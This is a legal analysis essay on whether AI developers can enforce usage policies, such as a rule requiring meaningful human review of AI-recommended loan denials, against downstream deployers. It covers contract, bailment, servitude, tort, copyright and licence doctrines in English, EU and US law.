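In *The Pioneer Container* (1994), cargo owners hired carriers under bills of lading that allowed the carriers to subcontract "on any terms", according to legalguide.ie. The carriers passed the goods to a shipowner whose own bills of lading required all claims to go to court in Taiwan, but the cargo owners sued in Hong Kong. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter reports that two of the three groups of owners had no contract with the shipowner. The Privy Council still held them to the Taiwan clause because they had given the carriers complete discretion over subcontracting. According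 to LawTeacher, a website of case summaries, the owners were bound even though they did not know about the clause.

Anthropic might argue that the lender is in the same position, since it chose to buy a tool that depended on other companies and left the arrangements to the software firm. This argument has two problems, apart from the fact that the lender's contract has no words like "on any terms".

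The rule depends on possession of goods, and the lender does not possess anything of Anthropic's. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or a cloud platform controls, and the lender receives only recommendations. English courts have been unwilling to treat digital information as something a person can possess. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a company managing a customer database could not withhold it as security for unpaid fees, although a garage can do this with a car.

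The rule also fits poorly because it binds the owner who handed over the goods by limiting what that owner can claim from the company that received them. In the loan example, the lender hands over its borrowers' files, which the software firm passes to Anthropic. If a court did extend the rule to data, the lender might have to accept Anthropic's limits on liability for losing those files. The rule would still not govern how the lender treats a recommendation that came back.

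Academic writers disagree about whether the rule should exist separately from contract law. Palmer, in *Sub-Bailment on Terms*, says it binds an owner who consents, expressly or by implication, whether or not there is a contract. *A Rule Adumbrated* argues that the rule duplicates contract law, because both rest on consent. If so, a developer would gain little by extending the rule to software, because the developer would still have to show that the deployer had consented.

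### Restrictions that follow a thing to its next owner

The buyer of a house may have to obey a restriction that an earlier owner accepted, such as a ban on building in the garden. English courts have enforced such restrictions on land since *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848). If they did the same for AI models, a developer's restriction could bind every later user who knew about it.

The best authority for extending the idea to goods is a remark by Lord Justice Knight Bruce in *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858), a case about a man who took a mortgage over a ship knowing that its owner had already hired it out. The judge thought that anyone who acquires property knowing of an earlier contract about its use should generally not use it in a way that contract forbids. In 1926 the Privy Council relied on this remark to stop the buyer of another ship, the *Lord Strathcona*, from using it inconsistently with a coal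 company's earlier ten-year hire.

Courts have been much less willing to enforce such restrictions outside shipping. In *Taddy v Sterious* (1904), a tobacco manufacturer could not enforce a minimum price against a retailer who had bought from a wholesaler, although the retailer knew about the condition. In *Port Line v Ben Line* (1958), Mr Justice Diplock declined to follow the *Strathcona* decision even for a ship. *Privity of Contract*, a note on that case in the *Sydney Law Review*, points out that the Privy Council's reasoning was not limited to ships and that *Taddy* concerned prices rather than use. It also criticises judges for apparently deciding whether they like such restrictions and then looking for reasons. Anthropic therefore has an argument for enforcing its policy against a deployer who never agreed to it, but a weak one.

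The lender would have a good defence even if Knight Bruce's remark were sound law for every kind of property. It has not acquired a model, a copy of one or anything else that Anthropic used to own. It pays the software firm for access to its tool. It also probably doesn't know what the software firm promised Anthropic, even if someone in its compliance department has read the public policy. *Tulk v Moxhay* covers negative duties, such as not building, whereas reviewing every loan takes staff and money. Anthropic could describe the rule as a ban on acting without a review, but courts look at what a duty requires in practice.

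American courts have also mostly refused to attach restrictions to goods. For a time, patent law provided a way around this. In *Mallinckrodt v. Medipart* (1992), a federal appeals court let the maker of a patented medical device enforce a limit on its use after sale. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about refilled printer cartridges, and held that a company's patent rights in an item end when it sells the item.

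Software seems to be an exception. In *The New Servitudes*, Van Houweling (2008) compared software licences to servitudes, which are restrictions and rights that stay attached to property when it changes hands. Her main example was Microsoft's Vista operating system, which would not install until the user clicked "I agree", so the licence reached everyone who installed a copy, including people who had never dealt with Microsoft. She thought courts should have the same concerns about these licences that they have long had about servitudes, which are that later owners may not know about a restriction, that it may outlast its purpose, and that it may harm people who never agreed to it.

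Courts usually enforce such licences as contracts because each new user clicks to accept them. The clerk never sees a screen that asks for this. If the loan tool showed one that named Anthropic and asked the lender to accept its usage policy, the lender might well have a contract with Anthropic, depending on whether it had enough notice. A developer that wants to hold its customers' customers to its policy could require software firms to show such a screen.

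Henderson and Lemley explain why a model's outputs are even harder to restrict than a program. In the software cases, the terms are generally attached to a specific thing and appear again when someone new uses it. A paragraph of text from ChatGPT carries no such terms, and OpenAI claims no ownership of it. The same is true of the recommendation to refuse a loan when it reaches the clerk.

This area of law could change. D’Onfro (2024), in *Contract-Wrapped Property*, reports that companies are starting to use licence-style terms for goods that contain no software. Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, argue that the law should allow restrictions on goods to bind later buyers, who would learn of them through registries and new technology. But their proposal concerns buyers of goods, and the lender has only bought a service.

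### Inducing the software firm to break its contract

Anthropic does not need a contract with the lender to sue it for inducing another party to breach its contract with Anthropic. The tort dates from *Lumley v Gye* (1853), in which a theatre manager persuaded the opera singer Johanna Wagner to break her contract with a rival manager. In the loan example, the relevant contract is the software firm's agreement with Anthropic, which allows the firm's Users to use Claude only in line with the policy.

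The Court of Appeal set out the requirements for inducing a breach of contract in *Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd v James Kemball Limited* (2021). Someone must have broken a contract, and the defendant must have persuaded, encouraged or assisted them to break it. The defendant must also have known about the contract and that its own conduct would lead to the breach. It must have intended the breach, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A lawful justification can be a defence.

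The facts of that case show why the clerk's behaviour may not be enough. The K-Line shipping group moved its container business into a joint venture with two other companies, which left its English subsidiary with no work to give James Kemball, a haulage firm it had promised a minimum number of jobs. Kemball sued the parent company. The Court of Appeal held that the claim had no real prospect of success, because the subsidiary had no choice about breaking its contract. Lord Justice Popplewell explained that a defendant's conduct must be capable of influencing the contracting party's decision whether to break the contract, so merely making performance impossible is not enough.

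If the lender's clerk rushes through the denials without the software firm's knowledge, the lender has not influenced any decision by the firm. The lender therefore has not persuaded the firm to breach its contract with Anthropic, even if the firm is in breach.

The position would be different if the tool made the clerk open each file and type a reason before confirming a denial, and the lender threatened to cancel unless the firm removed that step. If the firm removed it, knowing that Anthropic required a meaningful review, the lender would have persuaded the firm to break its contract with Anthropic.

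The case is harder if the firm finds out about the three-second reviews and keeps supplying the tool, while the lender keeps paying. Anthropic could argue that the lender was assisting the breach. In an earlier case that Lord Justice Popplewell discussed, the administrators of a company set up a new company, Mir Steel, to receive equipment that the old company was transferring in breach of a contract with its supplier. The claim against Mir Steel was strong enough to go to trial because the transfer could not happen without Mir Steel. The software firm likewise cannot supply Claude for unreviewed denials unless a customer is making them. But Mir Steel was part of the plan to break the contract, and the lender may just be using a tool it paid for.

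Intention is also difficult to prove. In *OBG Limited and others v. Allan and others* (2007), the leading case on the tort, Lord Hoffmann distinguished a breach that the defendant uses to get what it wants from one that is only a foreseeable consequence. His example was the singer Shirley Bassey, who had backed out of a recording, so the record company had to break its contracts with the backing musicians. He thought the musicians should not have been able to sue her, because she neither wanted nor needed those breaches. Similarly, a lender needs the software firm to break a contract if it demands the removal of the review step, but not if it only hurries its reviews to save money.

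*OBG* also distinguished this tort from causing loss by unlawful means, which would require Anthropic to show that the lender intended to harm it and did so by wrongfully interfering with the software firm's freedom to deal with Anthropic. A lender trying to process its loan applications does not intend to harm Anthropic.

### What a warning letter would change

A letter from Anthropic would mainly help to prove what the lender knew. Under *OBG*, the defendant must actually realise that it is causing a breach, and it is not enough that a sensible person would have. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a 1940 case in which the defendant took a secret industrial process from a rival's former employee, believing that the employee would own it if it could be patented. The defendant was not liable because the belief, though odd, was honest. However, a defendant who deliberately avoids the facts can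 be treated as if it knew them. In another case, union officials pushed a builder to end a subcontract without caring whether that would break it, and the court treated them as if they had known.

Until Anthropic sends it a letter, the lender can truthfully tell a court that it has never seen the software firm's contract. Even a compliance officer who has read the public usage policy would not know whether the firm had negotiated an exception. To remove that excuse, the letter should quote the clause that binds the firm, confirm that no exception applies, and explain why a three-second look breaks the rule. A lender that then ignored the letter would look a lot like the union officials.

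However, the letter does not create a duty, and rushed reviews do not count as persuasion just because the lender has received it. In England, a lender that received the letter and carried on as before would have the necessary knowledge but might still not have induced a breach. Anthropic should therefore write to the software firm as well. If the firm keeps supplying the tool once it knows about the reviews, that is its own choice. If the lender then emails the firm asking it to keep the tool running anyway, that email could be the best evidence in the case.

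An honest mistake can still protect the lender after the letter arrives. One defendant in *OBG* financed a property deal by two employees of another company. He knew they owed duties to their employer but wrongly thought the deal would not breach them, so he was not liable. *Meretz Investments NV & Anor v ACP Ltd & ORS*, Maitland Chambers' summary of a Court of Appeal decision from the same year, records that a defendant who believed it had a lawful right to act as it did lacked the necessary intention. The lender could ask the software firm in writing whether its reviews comply and keep the answer. If the firm replied that they did, and the lender believed it, Anthropic's claim would probably fail.

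If Anthropic tells the lender to stop using and paying for the tool, it may itself be inducing the lender to break its contract with the software firm. Anthropic might have a justification, but it could avoid the problem by asking the lender to review its loan denials properly, which the lender can do without breaking any contract.

The letter could have more effect in California. Its courts recognise a claim for disrupting a contract as well as for causing a breach, and in *Quelimane v. Stewart Title* (1998) the state's Supreme Court held that the defendant need only know that disruption is substantially certain to follow from its actions. A lender that ignored a detailed letter would find it much harder to argue that the disruption was accidental. The lender would probably rely on *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), in which the same court required an independently wrongful act when a party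 can end the contract at will. The software firm's contract with Anthropic may be of that kind, since Anthropic can end it on notice.

Some American courts have also dismissed interference claims because federal copyright law displaces them. Henderson and Lemley expect this to block many claims about copying a model's outputs. A claim about the clerk has a better chance of surviving, because Anthropic would be complaining about how the lender decides on loans, not copying.

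## Open-weight models and licence conditions

Anthropic can respond to the clerk's loan denials by cutting off the software firm, because Claude runs only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that power. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and pass copies to others, so the developer must rely on the licence published with the weights to restrict how the model is used.

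Suppose the loan tool runs on an open-weight model whose licence has the same rule about meaningfully reviewing loan denials. The developer wants the licence to bind whoever downloads the model and everyone who later gets a copy. A contract can't do that alone, because under the doctrine of privity it generally binds only the parties to it. Copyright might, because a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies its work without permission, even people it has never dealt with.

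Running a model means copying its weights into a computer's memory. Someone who got the weights third-hand needs the developer's permission to do that, and the licence is the only permission available, so they must either accept its terms or copy without permission. Programmers have long used this reasoning to make open-source licences follow software from one user to the next. The reasoning fails if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, and it may fail if the term the deployer broke was only a promise rather than a condition of the licence.

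### How licences pass on a usage policy

Meta incorporates its usage policy by reference into the licence for Llama, its best-known family of open-weight models. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires every user to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy" and gives the policy's web address in the same clause. The corresponding clause in the *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* expressly incorporates the policy. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was still the newest Llama on Meta's list of models in August 2026.

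The licence also exempts anyone who receives Llama from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product" from Section 2. That section requires companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. The duty to follow the usage policy is in Section 1, so as worded it still covers people who receive the model inside a product. Meta used the same two clauses for Llama 3.2.

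The lender's position therefore depends on whether it receives the model. If the software firm runs Llama on its own servers and sends the lender only recommendations, the lender has copied nothing and needs no licence. If the firm installs the tool on the lender's computers, the lender has a copy of the weights, and Meta requires the firm to supply the licence with them. Meta also treats using the model as acceptance of the licence. Whether a court would agree depends on how clearly the firm told the lender about it.

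Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models contain a pass-through clause. A firm that distributes one of those models must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable term in its agreement with the recipient, and must notify the recipient of them. Google counts offering the model as a hosted service as distribution, so a software firm serving a lender would need to include the restrictions in the lender's contract even if the weights never left the firm's servers. If the firm left them out, it would be in breach towards Google, but the lender would not have agreed to the restrictions. Anthropic's commercial terms do not require firms to include its use restrictions in their customer contracts.

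Developers of several research models have used OpenRAIL licences, which combine free access with a list of forbidden uses. Klyman found one on StarCoder 2, a coding model from the BigCode research group. These licences have a similar pass-through clause, but the list is attached to the licence itself, so anyone who has the licence has the whole list, and nobody can change it by editing a web page. OpenRAIL licences typically forbid fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. The lender would argue that its decisions were not fully automated because its clerk made them, however quickly.

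### Developers that have dropped use restrictions

Some developers have stopped using licence conditions to control how people use their models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced in April that the new models would be the first Gemma models released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It allows any use and mainly requires people who pass the software on to keep its notices and mark their changes. Google wanted developers to build without having to navigate "prescriptive terms of service". By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants of them.

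Meta's licensing has been less consistent. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model for personal machines, under Apache 2.0, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported. Two months later it released the much larger Muse Spark Open under a custom licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

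| Model | Released | Licence | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT, another standard open-source licence | None in the licence |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta's own | Usage policy adopted by reference |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence; a short separate policy requires users to obey the law |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
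| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Muse Model License | Limited commercial terms |

A lender whose supplier says that its tool "runs on Gemma" needs to know which version, because Google's earlier terms still govern the earlier models and a firm may have good reasons not to upgrade a tool that works.

An open-source licence also doesn't stop an intermediary from adding its own rules. If the software firm runs Gemma 4 on its own machines, no usage policy from Google comes with the licence, but if it uses the model through a cloud platform, it has to follow the platform's policy. Muse Spark Open is available through seven hosting companies and four download sites, so two firms using identical weights may have agreed to quite different rules.

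### Conditions and promises

A licence condition is a requirement on which the permission to copy depends. A firm that breaks one is copying without permission, and the owner can sue it for infringement. A promise, which American courts call a covenant, is an ordinary contract term, so only someone who made the promise can break it. The developer may therefore be able to sue a lender it has never dealt with if the review rule is a condition, but if the rule is a promise, the developer first has to show that the lender agreed to it.

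*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading American case on open-source conditions. Robert Jacobsen led a group of hobbyists who wrote free software for model trains. Its licence let people copy and modify the software "provided that" they kept the authors' notices and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product without doing so. The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a contract. On appeal, the Federal Circuit held that the requirements were conditions, partly because California courts usually read "provided that" as creating a condition.

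*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) went the other way. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft* while the player was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms of use. It argued that players who ran Glider lost their permission to use the game and so infringed Blizzard's copyright every time their computers loaded it into memory, and that MDY was liable for helping them.

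The Ninth Circuit held that the ban was a promise. It also held that breaking a term counts as infringement only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the work. Otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement simply by making its licence depend on it. (Blizzard still won on one claim under a different statute, about getting around its technical defences.)

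Usage policies look much more like Blizzard's ban than Jacobsen's notices. The clerk's three-second reviews involve no extra copying, because the weights would load into memory the same way if the clerk spent an hour on each file. A developer could redraft the rule to begin "this licence applies only if", but that wording would not be enough under *MDY*. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow *MDY*, and the *Jacobsen* court gave more weight to wording, so the redraft might work better elsewhere.

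A restriction in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* would probably pass the *MDY* test. For multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, Meta states that the licence's rights "are not being granted" to individuals living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. A Berlin lender that downloaded Llama 4 would be copying it without Meta's permission, whether or not the lender had agreed to the policy.

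Meta makes an exception for end users of products that contain these models, so the Berlin lender could still buy a loan tool built on Llama 4. Meta also states in its FAQ that an EU resident employed by a company outside the EU may use the models for that company's work, but not for personal purposes.

Termination gives developers another way to turn a breach of contract into copyright infringement. Meta can terminate the Llama licence if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. If the software firm broke the usage policy and kept running Llama after a termination notice, Meta's claim would be for copying without a licence. This is probably the best answer to *MDY*, but it still requires a copyright in the weights.

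### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley think that copyright probably does not protect model weights in the United States. American copyright requires a human author, and the training process sets the weights automatically. The developer chooses the data and the method, but not the value of each weight. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI image generator to instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley argue that the comparison also fits training, because a developer describes the result it wants and the machine works out the details.

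They also argue that weights are functional, essentially instructions for turning inputs into outputs. American copyright does not cover a procedure, system or method of operation.

The best argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though nobody writes those by hand either. Downloading a model also copies the whole file, as software piracy does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is produced from code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. A developer could still point to its staff's work in choosing examples and correcting the model's behaviour, which may involve more creative control than typing a prompt. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author, but that case concerned a picture whose owner had named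 a machine as its only author.

A developer might instead claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data. American law protects compilations only if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively, and collecting nearly everything on the internet hardly qualifies. Most developers also don't own the data. A developer could write some text itself, make the model memorise it and claim the copyright in that text. But few developers would want to do this, because it would support the authors suing AI companies, who argue that models contain copies of their work. European courts have divided on whether models contain such copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them.

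The small program that usually comes with the weights is probably protected, but it gives the developer little leverage because users can run the weights with other software.

English law may favour developers more. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. For weights, that would be the developer. The developer would still have to show that a file of numbers is an original literary work. The government has also consulted on abolishing the provision.

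The EU, unlike the United States, also has a database right, which protects substantial investment in gathering, checking or presenting data even if the result is not creative. But EU rules define a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and one weight means nothing without the others. The right is also limited to makers based in the EU, so it would not help an American developer even if weights qualified.

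Meta's experience suggests that the uncertainty already has practical effects. When copies of the first Llama model spread online in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests under US law to sites hosting them. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

### When copyright law displaces the contract

A developer without a copyright can still sue for breach of a contract that the deployer agreed to. But in the United States the deployer can argue that federal copyright law displaces (preempts) the claim. The deployer can make this argument whether it downloaded the model or used it through a developer's API, so it could matter to a software firm that clicked to accept Anthropic's terms.

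The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights, including contract rights, that are equivalent to copyright. American courts disagree about when a contract creates such a right. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a contractual ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed it.

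The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius could not sue for infringement because it did not own the lyrics. The court rejected the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying, a right that only copyright law can grant.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), William Alsup, a trial judge in California, applied a broader test, which asks whether a contract would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act. Bright Data had copied public posts from the social network X and sold them. X had only a non-exclusive licence to show its users' posts. Judge Alsup held that X could not use its terms to shut others out of material it did not own, cancel their right of fair use, or take facts such as usernames out of the public domain.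 He contrasted X's mass-market terms with a contract that two sophisticated companies had negotiated at arm's length.

Henderson and Lemley apply these rulings to the main kinds of AI restriction. They think bans on using outputs to train a competing model are the most likely to fail, because the developer, like Genius, would be using a contract to control the copying of material it does not own. Non-commercial licences have a better chance, since many courts treat them like a promise to pay for commercial use. Henderson and Lemley also give responsible-use terms better prospects than bans on competition, because a ban on impersonation, for example, protects privacy and reputation, which copyright law does not deal with.

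They illustrate this with a group that uses ChatGPT to write replies for a social media disinformation campaign. The group copies text at every step, but OpenAI's complaint would be about deception and damage to its own reputation. By contrast, they doubt that Midjourney, an image-generation company, could have enforced its old threat to collect money from users who infringed someone else's intellectual property, because that claim would have been about copying. They also warn that responsible-use terms could be hard to enforce if other courts adopt Judge Alsup's approach, since a developer would still be using private rules to control something it does not own.

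The rule on loan denials should still survive, because it protects loan applicants from careless decisions and does not restrict copying of the model or its outputs. A court might also treat it like the privacy laws that Judge Alsup thought copyright law should not preempt. A software firm that wants to escape the rule would do better to argue about notice or about what "meaningfully" requires.

Developers may want to avoid this dispute because many of them trained their models on websites whose terms forbade it, and they benefit if copyright law displaces those terms.

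Preemption of this kind is an American doctrine. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered website terms that banned automated copying of an airline's flight data. It held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, the EU's database rules do not prevent its owner from restricting use by contract. A developer suing in Germany could therefore be better off admitting that neither right protects the weights, provided the deployer had agreed to the developer's terms.

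### Copies that lose their licence

Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms changed or missing. They give no figures, but with more than 100,000 variants of Gemma alone, even a small error rate would leave many mislabelled copies.

A distributor who removes the licence terms is in the weakest legal position. Meta requires anyone who distributes Llama 4 to keep a notice stating that it is under the Llama licence. Like the conditions in *Jacobsen*, this requirement applies to the act of distributing copies, so distributing the model without the notice is probably infringement if copyright protects weights at all.

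A software firm that downloads the altered copy from a page showing no terms has not agreed to the usage policy and has no contract with the developer. If the page wrongly listed the model as Apache 2.0, the listing would not give the firm any permission that the developer had not given. The firm's ignorance would not be a complete defence to copyright infringement, because a copyright owner does not need to prove that an infringer knew about the licence. In the United States, the firm's best defence would be that the weights are not protected by copyright. Without a successful defence, it would have to stop using the model or accept the developer's terms from then on.

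A firm can avoid most of this by finding out which original model a variant came from and reading the licence on the developer's own page.

### Kimi K2.5, Fireworks AI and Cursor

A licence term can also change when a model passes through a commercial intermediary, as a dispute in March 2026 shows. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented it as Cursor's own and did not name another company's model. Someone later noticed a model identifier that contained "kimi-k2p5". Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

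Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. According to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, the modification requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in their interface. Cursor's reported revenue was over $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold.

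In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of a breach. One of Cursor's founders conceded that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been "a miss".

Whether Cursor had to display the name depends on contracts that outsiders cannot see. If Fireworks had a separate agreement with Moonshot that let its customers build products without displaying the name, the public licence did not matter. If Fireworks supplied the model under the public licence, Cursor had to show the name in its product, and a mention in a blog post would not have been enough. The first possibility fits Moonshot's statement better. In either case, Moonshot would struggle to sue over a use that it had publicly described as authorised.

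This term covers attribution, but a usage policy could change in the same way. If the software firm gets an open-weight model from a hosting company, the licence on the model's download page may be stricter or looser than the firm's contract with the host. The lender should ask the firm for both the model's name and the hosting contract's usage rules.

Cursor later based Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 too. A company whose programmers use either Cursor model receives code and suggestions, not weights, so Moonshot's licence does not require it to display anything.

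## How courts read an ambiguous prohibition

Suppose the lender signed the contract that attaches Anthropic's usage policy, and so promised the software firm that a qualified person would "meaningfully review" each loan recommendation. The firm thinks the clerk's three-second reviews broke that promise. The lender replies that "meaningfully" is ambiguous, and that a court should resolve the ambiguity against whoever supplied the word.

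The lender relies on contra proferentem, which a court would consider last. The rule matters only if two reasonable readings remain after the court has tried the ordinary ways of interpreting the words.

### Ordinary meaning, context and purpose

A court starts with what the words would mean to a reasonable person in the parties' position. It reads the sentence with the rest of the document and asks what the parties wanted to achieve. Under section 202 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, courts give the parties' main purpose "great weight" if they can identify it. They also read together all the documents that belong to one transaction, so the lender's order form would count as well as the attached policy. New York judges first ask whether the wording has more than one reasonable meaning,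 and look for the answer within the contract itself, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Returning Contra Proferentem to Its Roots* (2012).

Courts also try to read a contract so that every term has some effect. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 4*, part of a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, gives the example of a television network that in the afternoon may show only films suitable for everyone. Its contract to buy films for that slot requires each one to have "passed the admission test" of the censors. The distributor supplies an X-rated film and argues that it passed because the censors released it. The network wins, regardless of who wrote the contract, because the distributor's reading would leave the requirement with no effect.

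English courts also often resolve cases without the rule. In *Triple Point Technology v PTT* (2021), a contract capped a software supplier's liability but made an exception for "negligence". The customer's losses from careless work were about $14.7 million, and the cap was about $1 million. The supplier argued that "negligence" covered only wrongs that were not also breaches of the contract. Lord Leggatt replied that no reasonable person would understand the word that way. The UK Supreme Court gave the word its ordinary legal meaning, so the cap did not limit those losses.

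### Versions of the rule

Kryla-Cudna (2025), in *Internationality Overreach in the Interpretation of Uniform Private Law Conventions*, traces contra proferentem to Roman law and finds it in most modern legal systems. The usual justification is that whoever proposes a term should bear the risk that it is unclear. In consumer contracts the rule also protects the weaker party. Legal systems differ over who can use the rule and how early in interpretation it applies. The table compares the main versions, with the American wording taken from Trans-Lex, a database of commercial law, and Justia's *CA Civ Code § 1654* (2024).

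| Rule | Who loses if the term is unclear | Who can use the rule, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement (Second) of Contracts, section 206 | The party who supplied the words or from whom the document came | Anyone, when a court is choosing between reasonable meanings |
| California Civil Code, section 1654 | The party who caused the uncertainty | Anyone, if the other rules have not removed the doubt |
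| English common law | The party who put the term forward or, in another version, who benefits from it | Anyone, but it has a very limited role between businesses of equal bargaining power |
| UK Consumer Rights Act 2015, section 69 | The business | Consumers, whenever a term could have different meanings |
| EU Directive 93/13, article 5 | The business | Consumers, when there is doubt about a written term |
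| German Civil Code, section 305c(2) | The party who put forward the standard terms | Businesses as well as consumers |
| UNIDROIT Principles, article 4.6 | The party who supplied the term | Anyone whose contract the Principles govern, with less force if the parties negotiated the term |

The two consumer rules would help someone in Britain or the EU who pays for Claude for personal use and disagrees with Anthropic about an unclear ban. They don't help the lender, because it is a business.

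In California, jurors would read an ambiguous term against its drafter only if they still could not agree on its meaning after applying the other instructions, according to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 320. Interpretation* (2023). The notes to the instruction quote *Badie v. Bank of America*, a case about a bank that changed its customers' terms, on the rule's "particular force" in take-it-or-leave-it contracts. In *City of Hope v. Genentech* (2008), the California Supreme Court also allowed a jury to apply the rule to a negotiated contract.

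California has a second tie-breaker that may favour Anthropic. If two readings are otherwise equally proper, *Code of Civil Procedure section 1864* (Public.Law) requires the court to adopt the one that favours the party "in whose favor the provision was made". Anthropic could argue that it included the review rule for its own protection. The customer's best reply would be to cite *Badie*, since few customers have any say in a usage policy.

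The U.S. Supreme Court was even more cautious in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). An employee wanted to arbitrate on behalf of his colleagues as well as himself, and the agreement did not make clear whether he could. The Ninth Circuit applied contra proferentem, reading the agreement against the employer that had drafted it. Inside Privacy's *U.S. Supreme Court Affirms the Necessity of Express Authorization for Class Arbitration* explains that the Supreme Court reversed because contra proferentem is a rule of "last resort" and the Ninth Circuit should have turned to federal arbitration law first. That reasoning does not control a dispute about a usage policy, but a developer would certainly quote it.

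English law gives business customers the least help. *Persimmon Homes v Ove Arup* (2017), the source of the phrase "very limited role", concerned whether two clauses excluded engineers' liability for asbestos claims. The Court of Appeal found the clauses clear, according to O'Grady's report, *Persimmon Homes Ltd and others v Ove Arup & Partners Ltd*. The court left some room for the contra proferentem rule in indemnity clauses, according to A&O Shearman's *Limited role for contra proferentem rule in the interpretation of commercial contracts* (2017). A lender might therefore do slightly better with the rule if the software firm demanded that the lender cover the firm's losses.

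In *Triple Point*, Lord Leggatt went further and said the rule was losing its "last vestiges of independent authority". Parliament gave courts direct power over unreasonable exclusion clauses in 1977, so judges no longer needed strained readings to defeat them. In his view, a broader principle remains that a contract needs clear words to take away valuable rights the law would otherwise give. That principle does little for a deployer, whose right to use Claude comes only from the contract. The lender could try arguing that it is otherwise free to decide loans as it likes and that only clear words should restrict that freedom, but this stretches a principle judges developed for legal remedies.

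A lender in a German court would be better placed. Kryla-Cudna notes that Germany is among the countries that extend the rule to contracts between businesses, while others, such as the Netherlands, limit it to consumer contracts.

### Who supplied the words

Anthropic wrote the usage policy, but the software firm attached it to the lender's contract. The firm might argue that it should not be held responsible for another company's drafting.

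That excuse would fail under most versions of the rule. UNIDROIT's official comment on article 4.6 puts the risk of unclear wording on a party that supplies a term by using "standard terms prepared by others". The Restatement's test also covers the firm, because the contract came from the firm. vLex's *Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016), from a guide to Missouri law, cites a 1985 case in which adopting the language and submitting it to the other side was enough for the same result.

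According to Law Journal Newsletters, a New York court should instead examine who actually drafted the provision. Neither the lender nor the firm drafted it, so the rule might not apply between them. However, vLex's *Construction Against The Draftsman* describes New York courts applying the rule to standard forms that one party supplied, such as insurance policies, so the lender should probably win this point even in New York.

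The outcome under California's test is harder to predict because it depends on who caused the uncertainty in the wording. The firm could blame Anthropic, but the lender could answer that the firm chose to repeat the phrase without explaining it and that Anthropic is not a party to their contract. The lender's answer seems stronger, since a court applying the rule has to choose between the two parties in the dispute.

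The rule can also work against the lender. Large banks often buy software on their own standard forms. If the lender's form required every supplier to accept the AI developer's usage policy as part of the contract, the lender would be the party that supplied the wording. In a 2014 case about bowling alleys, quoted by Kryla-Cudna, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that doubt about a clause counted against the buyer because the buyer had supplied the form.

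When Amazon itself sells another developer's model, it is in the same position as the software firm, because it offers the developer's licence as part of its own contract. If Anthropic could enforce the lender's promise as a third party with rights under the contract, it would be enforcing a promise the lender made to the firm, so an unclear word that counted against the firm should count against Anthropic too.

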